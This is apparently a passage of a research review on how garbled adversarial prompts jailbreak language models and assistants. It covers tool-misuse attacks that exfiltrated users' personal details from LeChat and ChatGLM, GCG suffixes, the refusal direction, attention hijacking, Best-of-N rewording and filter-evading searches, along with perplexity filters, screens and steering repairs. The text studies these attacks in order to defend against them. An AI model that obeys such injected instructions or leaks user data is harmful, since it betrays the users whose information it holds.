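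Even for Qwen3.5-27B, the few English words may cause most of the effect. They are instructions to answer directly and give only a letter, which could be enough to change the model's style of answering. Deleting the gibberish and keeping the English would test this, but the comparison doesn't include such a prompt. The best reading for now is that these prompts cue a style of answering, and the gibberish may be mostly padding.

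### Garbled prompts and tool use

In the third case, garbled text made commercial assistants take an action. In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied assistants that can use tools, for example to browse the web or display an image. The victim is the user, who might paste in a prompt that someone has shared online or ask the assistant to summarise a page that contains one.

The researchers tested Mistral's LeChat and a Chinese assistant, ChatGLM. Their garbled prompts led both to pick out personal details from a conversation and send them to an outside server by misusing a feature that displays web images. The test used 25 conversations about job applications, visas and similar matters, with one attempt on each:

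| Assistant and prompt | Attempts that triggered the tool | Share of the sent terms that were personal details | Share of the personal details that were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, garbled | 100% | 70% | 41% |
| LeChat, plain wording | 44% | 80% | 48% |
| ChatGLM, garbled | 92% | 35% | 63% |
| ChatGLM, plain wording | 40% | 89% | 48% |

The last two columns cover only the attempts that triggered the tool. If the other attempts leaked nothing, the garbled prompt leaked about 41% of all the personal details on LeChat, compared with 21% for plain wording. On ChatGLM, the figures were about 58% and 19%.

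In a separate test on 98 general conversations, garbled prompts triggered the tool 85% to 99% of the time. Usage limits on the products prevented a comparison with plain wording.

The gibberish in these attacks acts as an instruction. The personal details differ from one conversation to the next, so the model has to infer what to look for and what to do with it, rather than produce a fixed text as in the experiments of Cherepanova and Zou. Fu and colleagues note that a reader who already knows the purpose of one of their prompts can see some signs of it in the text.

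An assistant may follow only part of such an instruction. Another garbled prompt triggered ChatGLM's tool in 96% of attempts but leaked no personal details, because the assistant always sent a term from the prompt instead.

A search had tuned the garbled prompts but not the plain wording, so these results don't show that garbled text controls an assistant better than readable text does. In the later tests by Hofer and colleagues, readable text did better than GCG. The main advantage of garbled text here is that it hides what the prompt does, since few people would knowingly paste in a plain request to leak their own details.

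The high success rates may also depend on how similar the models are. Fu and colleagues found their prompts using open models related to the ones behind the two products, and they say that transfer may not be possible without a related open model. This is consistent with Hofer and colleagues' finding that prompts transfer poorly between unrelated models.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and, four days later, stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside sites. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September, but the team had only begun work on the problem when they published in October.

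Mistral's fix changed the tool and left the language model as it was. The model could presumably still respond to the garbled prompt as before, but its response would no longer send anything to an outside server. The fix should also stop readable prompts that misuse the image feature.

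## What gibberish does inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply, but these recordings show only what correlates with a behaviour. To find a cause, researchers change some of those numbers while the model runs and check whether the reply changes. Studies of gibberish prompts include both kinds of evidence, sometimes in the same paper.

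### Layers, attention and the last position

A model keeps a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that starts out as the token's embedding. It then updates this state in a few dozen steps called layers. At position $j$, layer $\ell$ adds two things:

$$h_j^{(\ell)} = h_j^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_j + \text{feedforward}_j$$

Attention mixes information from the current token and all earlier ones, using weights that add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with separate weights. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, using thousands of units that each respond to some pattern in the state.

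Chat programs put a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the assistant's turn comes next. The model computes the first token of its reply from the final state at the last marker, so anything that determines whether the reply starts with "Sorry" or "Sure" must affect that state.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it. It can only affect the hidden states at its own tokens and the ones that follow, including the markers.

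### Whether machine-made prompts use the same pathways

Before asking about refusals, it helps to know whether a model processes gibberish in the same way as ordinary text. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested this with factual questions, such as which continent an island belongs to. One prompt written by people was "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y the answer. AutoPrompt found this one, which worked better:

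`[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]`

One study recorded which feed-forward units each prompt activated in two of Meta's OPT models, which have no chat training. Some of the prompts were made of arbitrary embeddings that match no real token. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds.

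In the larger model, two human-written prompts with similar activations tended to get the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.13 when one prompt was human-written and the other came from AutoPrompt. Two prompts can apparently reach the same answer through mostly different units.

For the units most typical of each kind of prompt, Kervadec and colleagues then listed the words in Wikipedia that activated them most. In the smaller model, the units for human-written prompts responded to words like "why" and "really". Those for AutoPrompt's prompts often responded to programming terms like "iterator" and "filename". The researchers suggest that only human-written prompts use "a genuinely linguistic circuit", but 14 units of the first type and four of the second are weak evidence for this. The larger model had six and four such units, and its AutoPrompt units responded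 to many ordinary words.

This evidence is only correlational. The researchers didn't switch any of the units off, so we don't know whether the prompts would work without them. They also didn't compare AutoPrompt's prompts with random tokens, which might activate the same units just by being odd. They did run AutoPrompt on three copies of the larger model with random weights, and accuracy was 0% in nearly all cases. The pathways that gibberish uses must therefore come from training, even though the training text probably contained no similar gibberish.

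### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the hidden state that controls refusal. They recorded states near the end of the prompt for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

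The result is a direction $r$ in the space of hidden states. The projection $h \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert$ measures how far a state $h$ lies along it.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the refusal direction to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones. These are interventions, so the direction has a causal role in refusal.

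A toy model with two numbers per state shows what a suffix might do. Suppose two harmful requests give the states (4, 7) and (6, 5), with an average of (5, 6), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The difference between the averages is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the projection of a state $(a, b)$ onto $r$ is $0.6a + 0.8b$. The harmful average projects to 7.8 and the harmless one to 2.8. Suppose the model refuses whenever the projection is above the midpoint, 5.3.

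| Prompt | State | Projection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (6, 5) | 7.6 | Refuse |
| Request with random tokens added | (6, 4.5) | 7.2 | Refuse |
| Request with a gibberish suffix | (5, 1) | 3.8 | Comply |

The gibberish suffix moves the state by (−1, −4), which is 3.8 units back along the refusal direction and 1.6 units at right angles to it.

Arditi and colleagues found that a gibberish suffix brought a small Qwen model's internal state close to the states harmless requests produce, while random tokens didn't. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction also gave less weight to the request and more to the suffix. This part of the study was only observational and covered one suffix on one model.

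In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement on a much larger scale. For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99. They then tested which measurements predicted success.

The push back along the refusal direction was the best predictor of success for three of the models. With the other measurements held at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen2.5-3B, 37 on Llama-2-7B and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna-13B, the push mattered less than how strongly the request alone activated the direction. Movement at right angles to that direction had a smaller effect, and was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two. Similarity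 in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

These results are also correlations, but the researchers measured the push before the model wrote anything, so the reply can't have caused it.

### More than one direction

Later studies dispute the claim by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for sets of directions in which every positive mixture also controls refusal. It found sets with up to five independent directions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

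Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question lacks necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs of directions scored 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0.

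However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly affected how it worded the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the model mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in four categories unrelated to safety.

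The basic result seems to hold for some newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the same calculation gave a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers checked that the direction worked by adding and removing it.

A single direction is a useful but incomplete representation of refusal. Ball and colleagues measured the push along only one direction, so some of the movement they recorded as at right angles to refusal may have been along other refusal directions.

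### How a suffix displaces the request

To explain why the state moves, one can trace where the information at the last marker comes from. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* measures this with a dominance score. Let $c$ be everything that attention adds to the last marker's state in one layer, and let $c_T$ be the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The group's dominance is

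$$D_T = \frac{c_T \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if $c = (4, 0)$, a suffix that contributes (3.6, 1) has a score of 0.9, and a request that contributes (0.2, −1) has a score of 0.05.

In Gemma 2 2B, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other additions to a request, including formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak prompt. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output came from the suffix rather than the request.

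The researchers then compared 350 suffixes. Those with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where it was strongest. This is a moderate correlation, accounting for about 30% of the variation in the ranks. The first and last layers showed no such correlation. The pattern remained when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a result of the attack succeeding. They found similar correlations in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

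They also tested causation in three ways. First, they took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma and blocked the markers from getting any information directly from the suffix. Nearly all the attacks failed, which isn't surprising because the model already refused these requests without a suffix. Blocking the direct route from the suffix to the tokens of the reply was more informative. It only occasionally stopped an attack, so the suffix evidently has most of its effect before the reply begins.

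Even when the researchers wrote an affirmative opening for the model, blocking the suffix's route to the markers stopped most of the attacks. So although GCG searches only for suffixes that make the model say "Sure, here is", these suffixes seem to make the rest of the answer more likely too.

Second, the researchers paired failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attack to the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded. However, the copied output includes everything attention brought to the markers, not only the part from the suffix.

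Third, they reduced the strength of the top 1% of attention links from the user's text to the markers by 90%. This doesn't require identifying the suffix. On test sets where about 60% of attacks had originally worked, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma, 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about two percentage points. The drop in successful attacks is the best evidence that the unusually strong attention is part of why the attacks work. But the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, and a new search on the modified models might find more effective ones.

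### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which they answered. The direction they found could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

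In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the hidden states at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last marker grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues calculated one direction at each position and found that the two directions have different effects. They gave the model a harmless request, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and asked it whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", because a refusal might also begin with "No".

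With GCG suffixes, the refusal signal fell, but the harmfulness signal often stayed high. When the researchers used the sign of the harmfulness signal as a detector, they got these detection rates for attacks that had worked:

| Model | Gibberish suffixes | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% | 75% |

Persuasive rewordings and gibberish suffixes seem to work differently. A rewording often lowers the harmfulness signal, while a suffix usually leaves that signal in place and lowers only the refusal signal.

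The evidence about suffixes is correlational, because the interventions in this study tested the directions and not the attacks. The comparison also has no harmless requests with gibberish attached, so we can't tell how much of the signal is a response to the request and how much to strange text.

*HARC* (2026) reports that a similar separation appears in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and that the structure also appears across five model families. In the Llama model, the directions differ most in late layers. The researchers hypothesize that some attacks succeed by exploiting this difference.

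### A nearby boundary or a bypass

A suffix may succeed because the request was already close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a slight push was enough. If so, the requests nearest the boundary should be the easiest to break. Ball and colleagues found that a request's starting position along the refusal direction, taken alone, predicted success only on Vicuna. Once they accounted for the size of the push, starting position also mattered on Qwen and Llama 2.

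Ball and colleagues found that the most successful suffixes greatly reduced the alignment of the model's internal state with the refusal direction, while the least successful ones barely changed it. They also reworded each request in ten ways. Versions that activated the refusal direction more were slightly harder to break, but the correlation with attack success was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. A suffix seems to succeed mostly because it moves the state a long way, and less because the request started close to the refusal boundary.

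The evidence fits a bypass better. A suffix can't change the states at the request's own tokens, and the harmfulness signal usually survives, but less of this information reaches the markers. The refusal mechanism still works, since blocking the suffix's route to the markers brings the refusal back. A bypass would also explain why one suffix can work on many different requests, because a suffix that crowds out one request will probably crowd out others.

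MBZUAI's *How jailbreak attacks work and a new way to stop them* (2025) gives a rival account that also uses the word "boundary". The article reports that researchers at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, analysed over 30,000 prompts and found that jailbreak attacks shift activations outside a "safety boundary", mostly in low and middle layers. Lang Gao, one of the researchers, criticises earlier studies for using only about 100 prompts and for assuming that a straight line can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team stopped 98% of attacks on four older models by using a penalty to keep activations inside the boundary.

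On this account, an attacked prompt puts the model in an unusual internal state. Zhao and colleagues found instead that accepted harmful requests look like accepted harmless ones at the last marker. Both could be right, because the two groups measured different things in different layers. An unusual state would also fit Cherepanova and Zou's finding that gibberish prompts form their own cluster. But the MBZUAI result covers jailbreaks in general, so it provides little evidence about gibberish in particular.

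A bypass doesn't mean that refusals are locally robust, because a small change in the text could still cause a large change inside the model. The suffix experiments all added a run of tokens, and Ball and colleagues used reworded requests mainly to test how well suffixes worked on them. Testing whether ordinary edits can also weaken the refusal signal would require changing a word or two of a refused request, with no suffix attached, and measuring how far the model's internal state moves.

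## How refusals change under small edits to the request

The most direct way to test whether refusals are locally robust is to edit a refused request while keeping it readable, then ask again. Heverin did this in January 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both since replaced by newer models.

He started with 65 requests that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, including requests for ransomware notes and malicious code. He then made 25 variants of each. Some variants gave the model a role, such as researcher, or made the request hypothetical. Others changed the amount of detail, set limits on the answer or asked about general concepts. If a chatbot refused to give lasagne recipes, for example, one variant might ask how a food historian would make lasagne.

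| Model | Variants tested | Refused | Partly answered | Fully answered | Requests with at least one answered variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,625 | 95.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,649 | 94.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 31.8% |

### From 5% of variants to a third of requests

Suppose every variant has the same chance $p$ of getting at least a partial answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ variants gets an answer is then

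$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $n = 25$, the formula gives 67% for GPT-4o, where $p$ is 4.37%, and 74% for GPT-4.1, where $p$ is 5.28%. The observed shares are less than half of these values. On GPT-4o, 18 requests had an answered variant, while the formula predicts about 44.

On GPT-4o, the answered variants were concentrated in 18 of the 65 requests. These vulnerable requests had about four answered variants each, or 16% of their variants, and the other 47 had none. Some requests may be much easier to get past the model than others, or variants of the same request may tend to succeed or fail together because they resemble each other. Either way, the overall rate of 4% is a poor estimate of how often the model will answer variants of a particular request.

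A request whose 25 variants were all refused may still have other variants nearby that would be answered. If each variant had an 11% chance of being answered, about one request in twenty would still get 25 refusals in a row. So 28% and 32% probably underestimate the share of requests that have an answered variant nearby.

Heverin found that the type of content requested affected refusals much more than the type of edit. GPT-4o answered 16.0% of variants asking for ransomware text and GPT-4.1 answered 24.0%, while neither model answered any variant asking for malware code. But the ransomware category may have contained only one request with 25 variants, since 16.0% and 24.0% are 4 and 6 out of 25, although larger groups could produce the same percentages.

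Some of the answers may also have been appropriate. Heverin meant the edits to keep the harmful intent, but several of the edited requests were for a high-level or conceptual description. A chatbot that won't give a lasagne recipe could reasonably explain what lasagne is, and that wouldn't be a failure of robustness.

### Random replies and changed wording

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can be refused one time and answered the next. Heverin took one reply per variant, so it is hard to tell whether the edit or chance produced an answer.

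*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect of chance by running identical prompts with five different random seeds, which determine the random picks. At temperature 1, where a program samples from the model's own probabilities, 12% to 24% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% still switched. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware probably caused some of the switches at temperature 0, and judge errors caused others, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5. The models and prompts differ from Heverin's, but chance could plausibly account for a good part of his result.

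The two sources of variation can be separated by trying several edits and taking several replies to each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, writes the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer as

$$\text{ASR}(N, M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\langle (1 - p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\big]^N \Big\rangle_b$$

Here $N$ is the number of edits, $M$ is the number of replies per edit, and $p_{b,a}$ is the chance that edit $a$ of request $b$ gets a harmful answer. The inner angle brackets average over edits, and the outer ones over requests.

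Suppose that one edit in ten gives a request a 50% chance of an answer, and the other nine never work. The average chance is 5%. With 100 replies in total, the chance of at least one answer depends on how they are divided:

| Edits × replies per edit | One edit in ten works half the time | Every edit works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 10 × 10 | 65% | 99.4% |
| 1 × 100 | 10% | 99.4% |

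If the edit makes no difference, as in the last column, repeating one prompt works as well as trying new ones. A gap between the rows shows that the wording matters.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) made a similar comparison on commercial models, using random surface changes to the text that left the request recognisable. Chance alone can't explain how often these edits worked. With 500 tries per request, they got models to comply with 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original did, depending on the model. They still worked at temperature 0, though the success rate was up to 28 percentage points lower than at temperature 1.

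Most of the successful edits did not work reliably. When the researchers reran them 100 times at temperature 1, the average share of harmful replies was between 15% and 46%, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the 46% average, though it gave a harmful answer to only 0.6% of the unedited requests when asked once. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 46% covers only requests for which some edit had already produced a harmful answer, and those are presumably the easier ones. Still, the edits seem to make a harmful answer much more likely, but not certain.

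Biroli found that much of an edit's effect can be predicted before the reply begins. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear readout of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted 69% of the variation in success between edits of the same request. Most of his edits added small amounts of random noise to the embeddings, which nobody could do by typing, but he reports that character changes showed the same general pattern.

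Random changes to the text don't show whether refusals are locally fragile or just fail on unfamiliar text, because the edited request is close to the original in meaning but unlike most safety training data. Heverin's variants are better evidence of local fragility because they are written in ordinary English.

### How success grows with the number of variants

Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests. If $S(N)$ is the share of requests with at least one success after $N$ variants, their results roughly followed a power law:

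$$-\log S(N) = aN^{-b}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 variants predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 variants and 78% after 10,000. If all requests had been equally easy, the first figure would mean that each variant had about a 0.5% chance of success, and 10,000 variants would have succeeded on practically every request. The success rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that requests differ widely in difficulty. This fits the clustering in Heverin's data.

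Biroli disputes the power law. In his tests on small open models, the share of requests still unbroken, $1 - S$, fell more and more steeply on a logarithmic scale, with an exponent that rose from 0.1 at two variants to above 2 at several hundred. Hughes and colleagues instead fitted $-\log S$, which is close to $1 - S$ only when $S$ is near 1. The later rise in the exponent is therefore evidence against their curve, at least for the models Biroli tested, but the low exponent at the start is not.

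He proposes instead that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. His formula, fitted to at most 100 edits, predicted the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 edits to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. An earlier formula was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. He also argues that an apparent switch to exponential decay at large $N$, reported in other work, comes from using a limited set of requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve depends only on that request's chance of being broken.

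Judge errors are a bigger problem when there are many tries. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, 100 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In Biroli's study, one AI judge flagged 4.4% of replies and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check, people found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. His formula predicted well with either judge, but the absolute success rates mean little. Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this problem by reviewing the flagged replies by hand.

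### Screening the variants first

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a separate check could catch edited requests before they reached the chatbot. The system asks a language model several times whether a prompt is dangerous or an attempt at trickery. Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive.

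Llama-3-8B was tested on 5,000 random variants of each of the 159 requests. Of these 795,000 variants, 26,946 (3.4%) succeeded, and a random 1,000 of those became test cases for the screens. A screen running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 99.9% of them, and one running on Llama-3-8B itself blocked 99.8%. Across all the sets of edited prompts, the screens blocked between 99.5% and 100%.

The same Llama model that had answered a dangerous prompt as a chatbot could usually recognise the danger when asked to judge the prompt. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The odd spelling may also have helped the model recognise these prompts, since it was instructed to look for trickery when screening them.

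Armstrong and colleagues expect screening to make this kind of attack about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of the power law. If one successful variant in 500 gets past the screen, an attacker needs 500 times as many variants to get the same number of successes. This estimate assumes that the screen's misses are spread evenly over requests. But two of the three successful variants that got past at least one screen were requests for one-sided political articles, as were both of the unedited requests that the Llama screen missed. For requests that the screen rates as clearly dangerous, extra variants may help much less than the estimate implies. On the other hand, nobody had designed the variants to fool the screen.

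The screens blocked at most one of 250 ordinary prompts. The test did not include harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, so a screen could do well on it and still block many such prompts.

### Testing a repair on its neighbours

In *PatchBench* (October 2026), Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues tested harmful and harmless neighbours together. They collected 400 cases in which an open model had given clearly harmful help, 50 from each of eight models. The models always picked the most likely next token, which largely rules out random sampling as the cause of these failures.

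For each failure, another language model wrote 29 neighbours. Nineteen were versions of the harmful request: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten were harmless requests that either copied its structure or reused its harmful words. For "How do I steal a car?", they might include "How do I wash a car?" and "How common is car theft?"

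The researchers then applied four repairs that push a model's internal state toward refusal while it runs. A good repair should make the model refuse the original request and its 19 harmful versions, but still answer the ten harmless prompts. These are the averages over four models, with changes on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in percentage points:

| Repair | Harmful versions refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
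|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |

Even without a repair, the four models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful versions, although they had answered the original requests, so rewording can restore a refusal as well as remove one. This is partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose requests that the model had answered, and some of those answers probably depended on chance details of the wording. But the models still answered most of the harmful versions, so these failures persist across a fairly broad range of rewordings. The gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou tested were much more fragile.

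AST refused harmful requests most often, but it also refused almost half of the harmless neighbours. It adds the same push toward refusal to every prompt, while the other three methods adjust the push to the prompt. This kind of damage may not show up on a general test such as MMLU. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but reduced the share of harmless neighbours answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

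The results don't depend much on which model wrote the neighbours. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large to write them, the average scores of the repairs changed by at most about six points. The same trade-off appeared on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, although there AlphaSteer refused more harmless prompts than any other method and AST was among the most selective.

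### Scoring individual requests

Researchers have also tried to summarise local robustness in one number per input. Heverin uses the entropy of the outcomes for a request's variants:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of variants that end in refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request with 24 refusals and one full answer scores 0.24, and one with 25 refusals scores 0. The median was 0 for both models, as most requests had no answered variants. But a request with 25 full answers would also score 0, so the score measures consistency and has to be read alongside the refusal rate.

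Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, avoid making variants altogether. They compare the distance between two inputs $p$ and $q$ in a model's first layer, $d_X$, with their distance in the last layer, $d_Y$. The ratio is $\gamma(p,q) = d_Y / d_X$, and the score of an input is the average over its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(p)$ in the dataset:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(p)|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \left(\gamma(p,q)^3 + \gamma(p,q)^{-3}\right)$$

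A pair contributes 2, the lowest possible value, if its distance doesn't change, and about 8.1 if its distance doubles or halves. A high score means that the model maps either similar inputs farther apart or different ones closer together.

The score does predict how much the model's representation of a text changes after small edits. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 film reviews before and after deleting, inserting and swapping pieces of them. The average similarity between the original and edited representations was 0.999 for the 1% of reviews with the lowest scores and 0.915 for the 1% with the highest, where 1 means no change in direction.

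The evidence about refusals is thinner. GCG worked more often on the highest-scoring 1% of AdvBench requests than on a random 1%, but the version of AdvBench used had only 520 harmful instructions, so each group had about five requests. The score also measures how far the model's internal state moves, not whether its decision changes. Whether a movement changes the decision depends on how close the request was to the boundary between refusal and compliance, so a tiny movement can be enough for one request while a large one still leaves another refused.

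## Filters, randomised copies and proven bounds

A defence against gibberish attacks has to exploit some difference between them and ordinary prompts. Testing a defence therefore also tests an idea about the gibberish, for example that it works only because it is strange, or that it stops working when slightly changed.

### Filtering by perplexity

The most obvious difference is that gibberish is very improbable as text. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

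$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1,000 means the text was about as hard for the model to predict as a series of random picks from 1,000 tokens. A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) compared 1,407 prompts made with GCG with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, often because they were very short or contained code, maths, foreign words or misspellings. The best single threshold was 997. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" has one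 of 1,045, so a filter with a threshold of 997 would reject the sentence because of one typo.

GCG adds a long suffix to a complete request, so its prompts are always longer than many of the odd but harmless ones. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. They don't report a false-alarm rate, but their published scores are consistent with about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. The classifier would probably do worse in practice, because its training and test prompts came from the same collections. It also missed all 23 human-written jailbreak prompts, which read like normal text.

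In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got through, but the filter rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions. A second version checks every stretch of ten tokens separately and rejects the prompt if any stretch has too high a perplexity. It rejected 9% of ordinary instructions on average, with a range of 2% to 16% depending on the model used to calculate perplexity. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, this version would raise nearly 90 false alarms for every attack it caught.

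Gibberish was just as easy to detect in a more recent test. Some developers use GCG to make secret prompts, called fingerprints, that reveal whether someone else's product runs on a copy of their model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tests whether someone hiding a copy could detect the fingerprints and refuse to answer them. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated 128 fingerprints from real user queries almost perfectly. The paper notes that perplexity is the best possible statistic for telling uniformly random tokens from text that follows the model's own predictions. GCG's strings aren't random, but Cherepanova and Zou found that they have almost the same perplexity as random tokens.

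### Searches that take the filter into account

GCG has no reason to avoid strange text, so these results don't show that a suffix has to be strange to work. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding a fluency penalty to the loss, giving perplexity a weight of $\alpha$ and the target text a weight of $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all the prompts passed the filter that scores the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed the stricter one that checks ten tokens at a time. With larger values of $\alpha$, the suffixes worked no better than having no suffix at all. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak to find suffixes that were both fluent and effective, and warned that this could change quickly.

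By 2024, several methods could produce fairly fluent attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues built a stronger search for attacks and tested it on Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter. It succeeded on an average of 99.3% of 50 AdvBench requests over three runs.

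They also tested which parts of the search mattered. With a limit of 100 rounds, the search succeeded 88% of the time when it scored candidates on the whole system, including the filter, and 8% when it scored them on the model alone. A filter can therefore look strong only because the scoring left it out. Choosing candidates by gradient lowered the success rate from 88% to 43%, which fits the earlier evidence that the gradient ranks swaps poorly.

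Chen and colleagues used the refusal-phrase test, so their success rates are probably somewhat too high. Even so, suffixes can apparently work without being as strange as the ones GCG finds. They may still be far from normal prose, because the filter averages over the whole prompt and has to let some odd but harmless text through.

### Rewording the prompt or splitting it differently

A system can also change a prompt before the chatbot sees it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, which usually dropped the gibberish and kept the request. These are the attack success rates:

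| Model | Plain request | Request with suffix | Paraphrase of request with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

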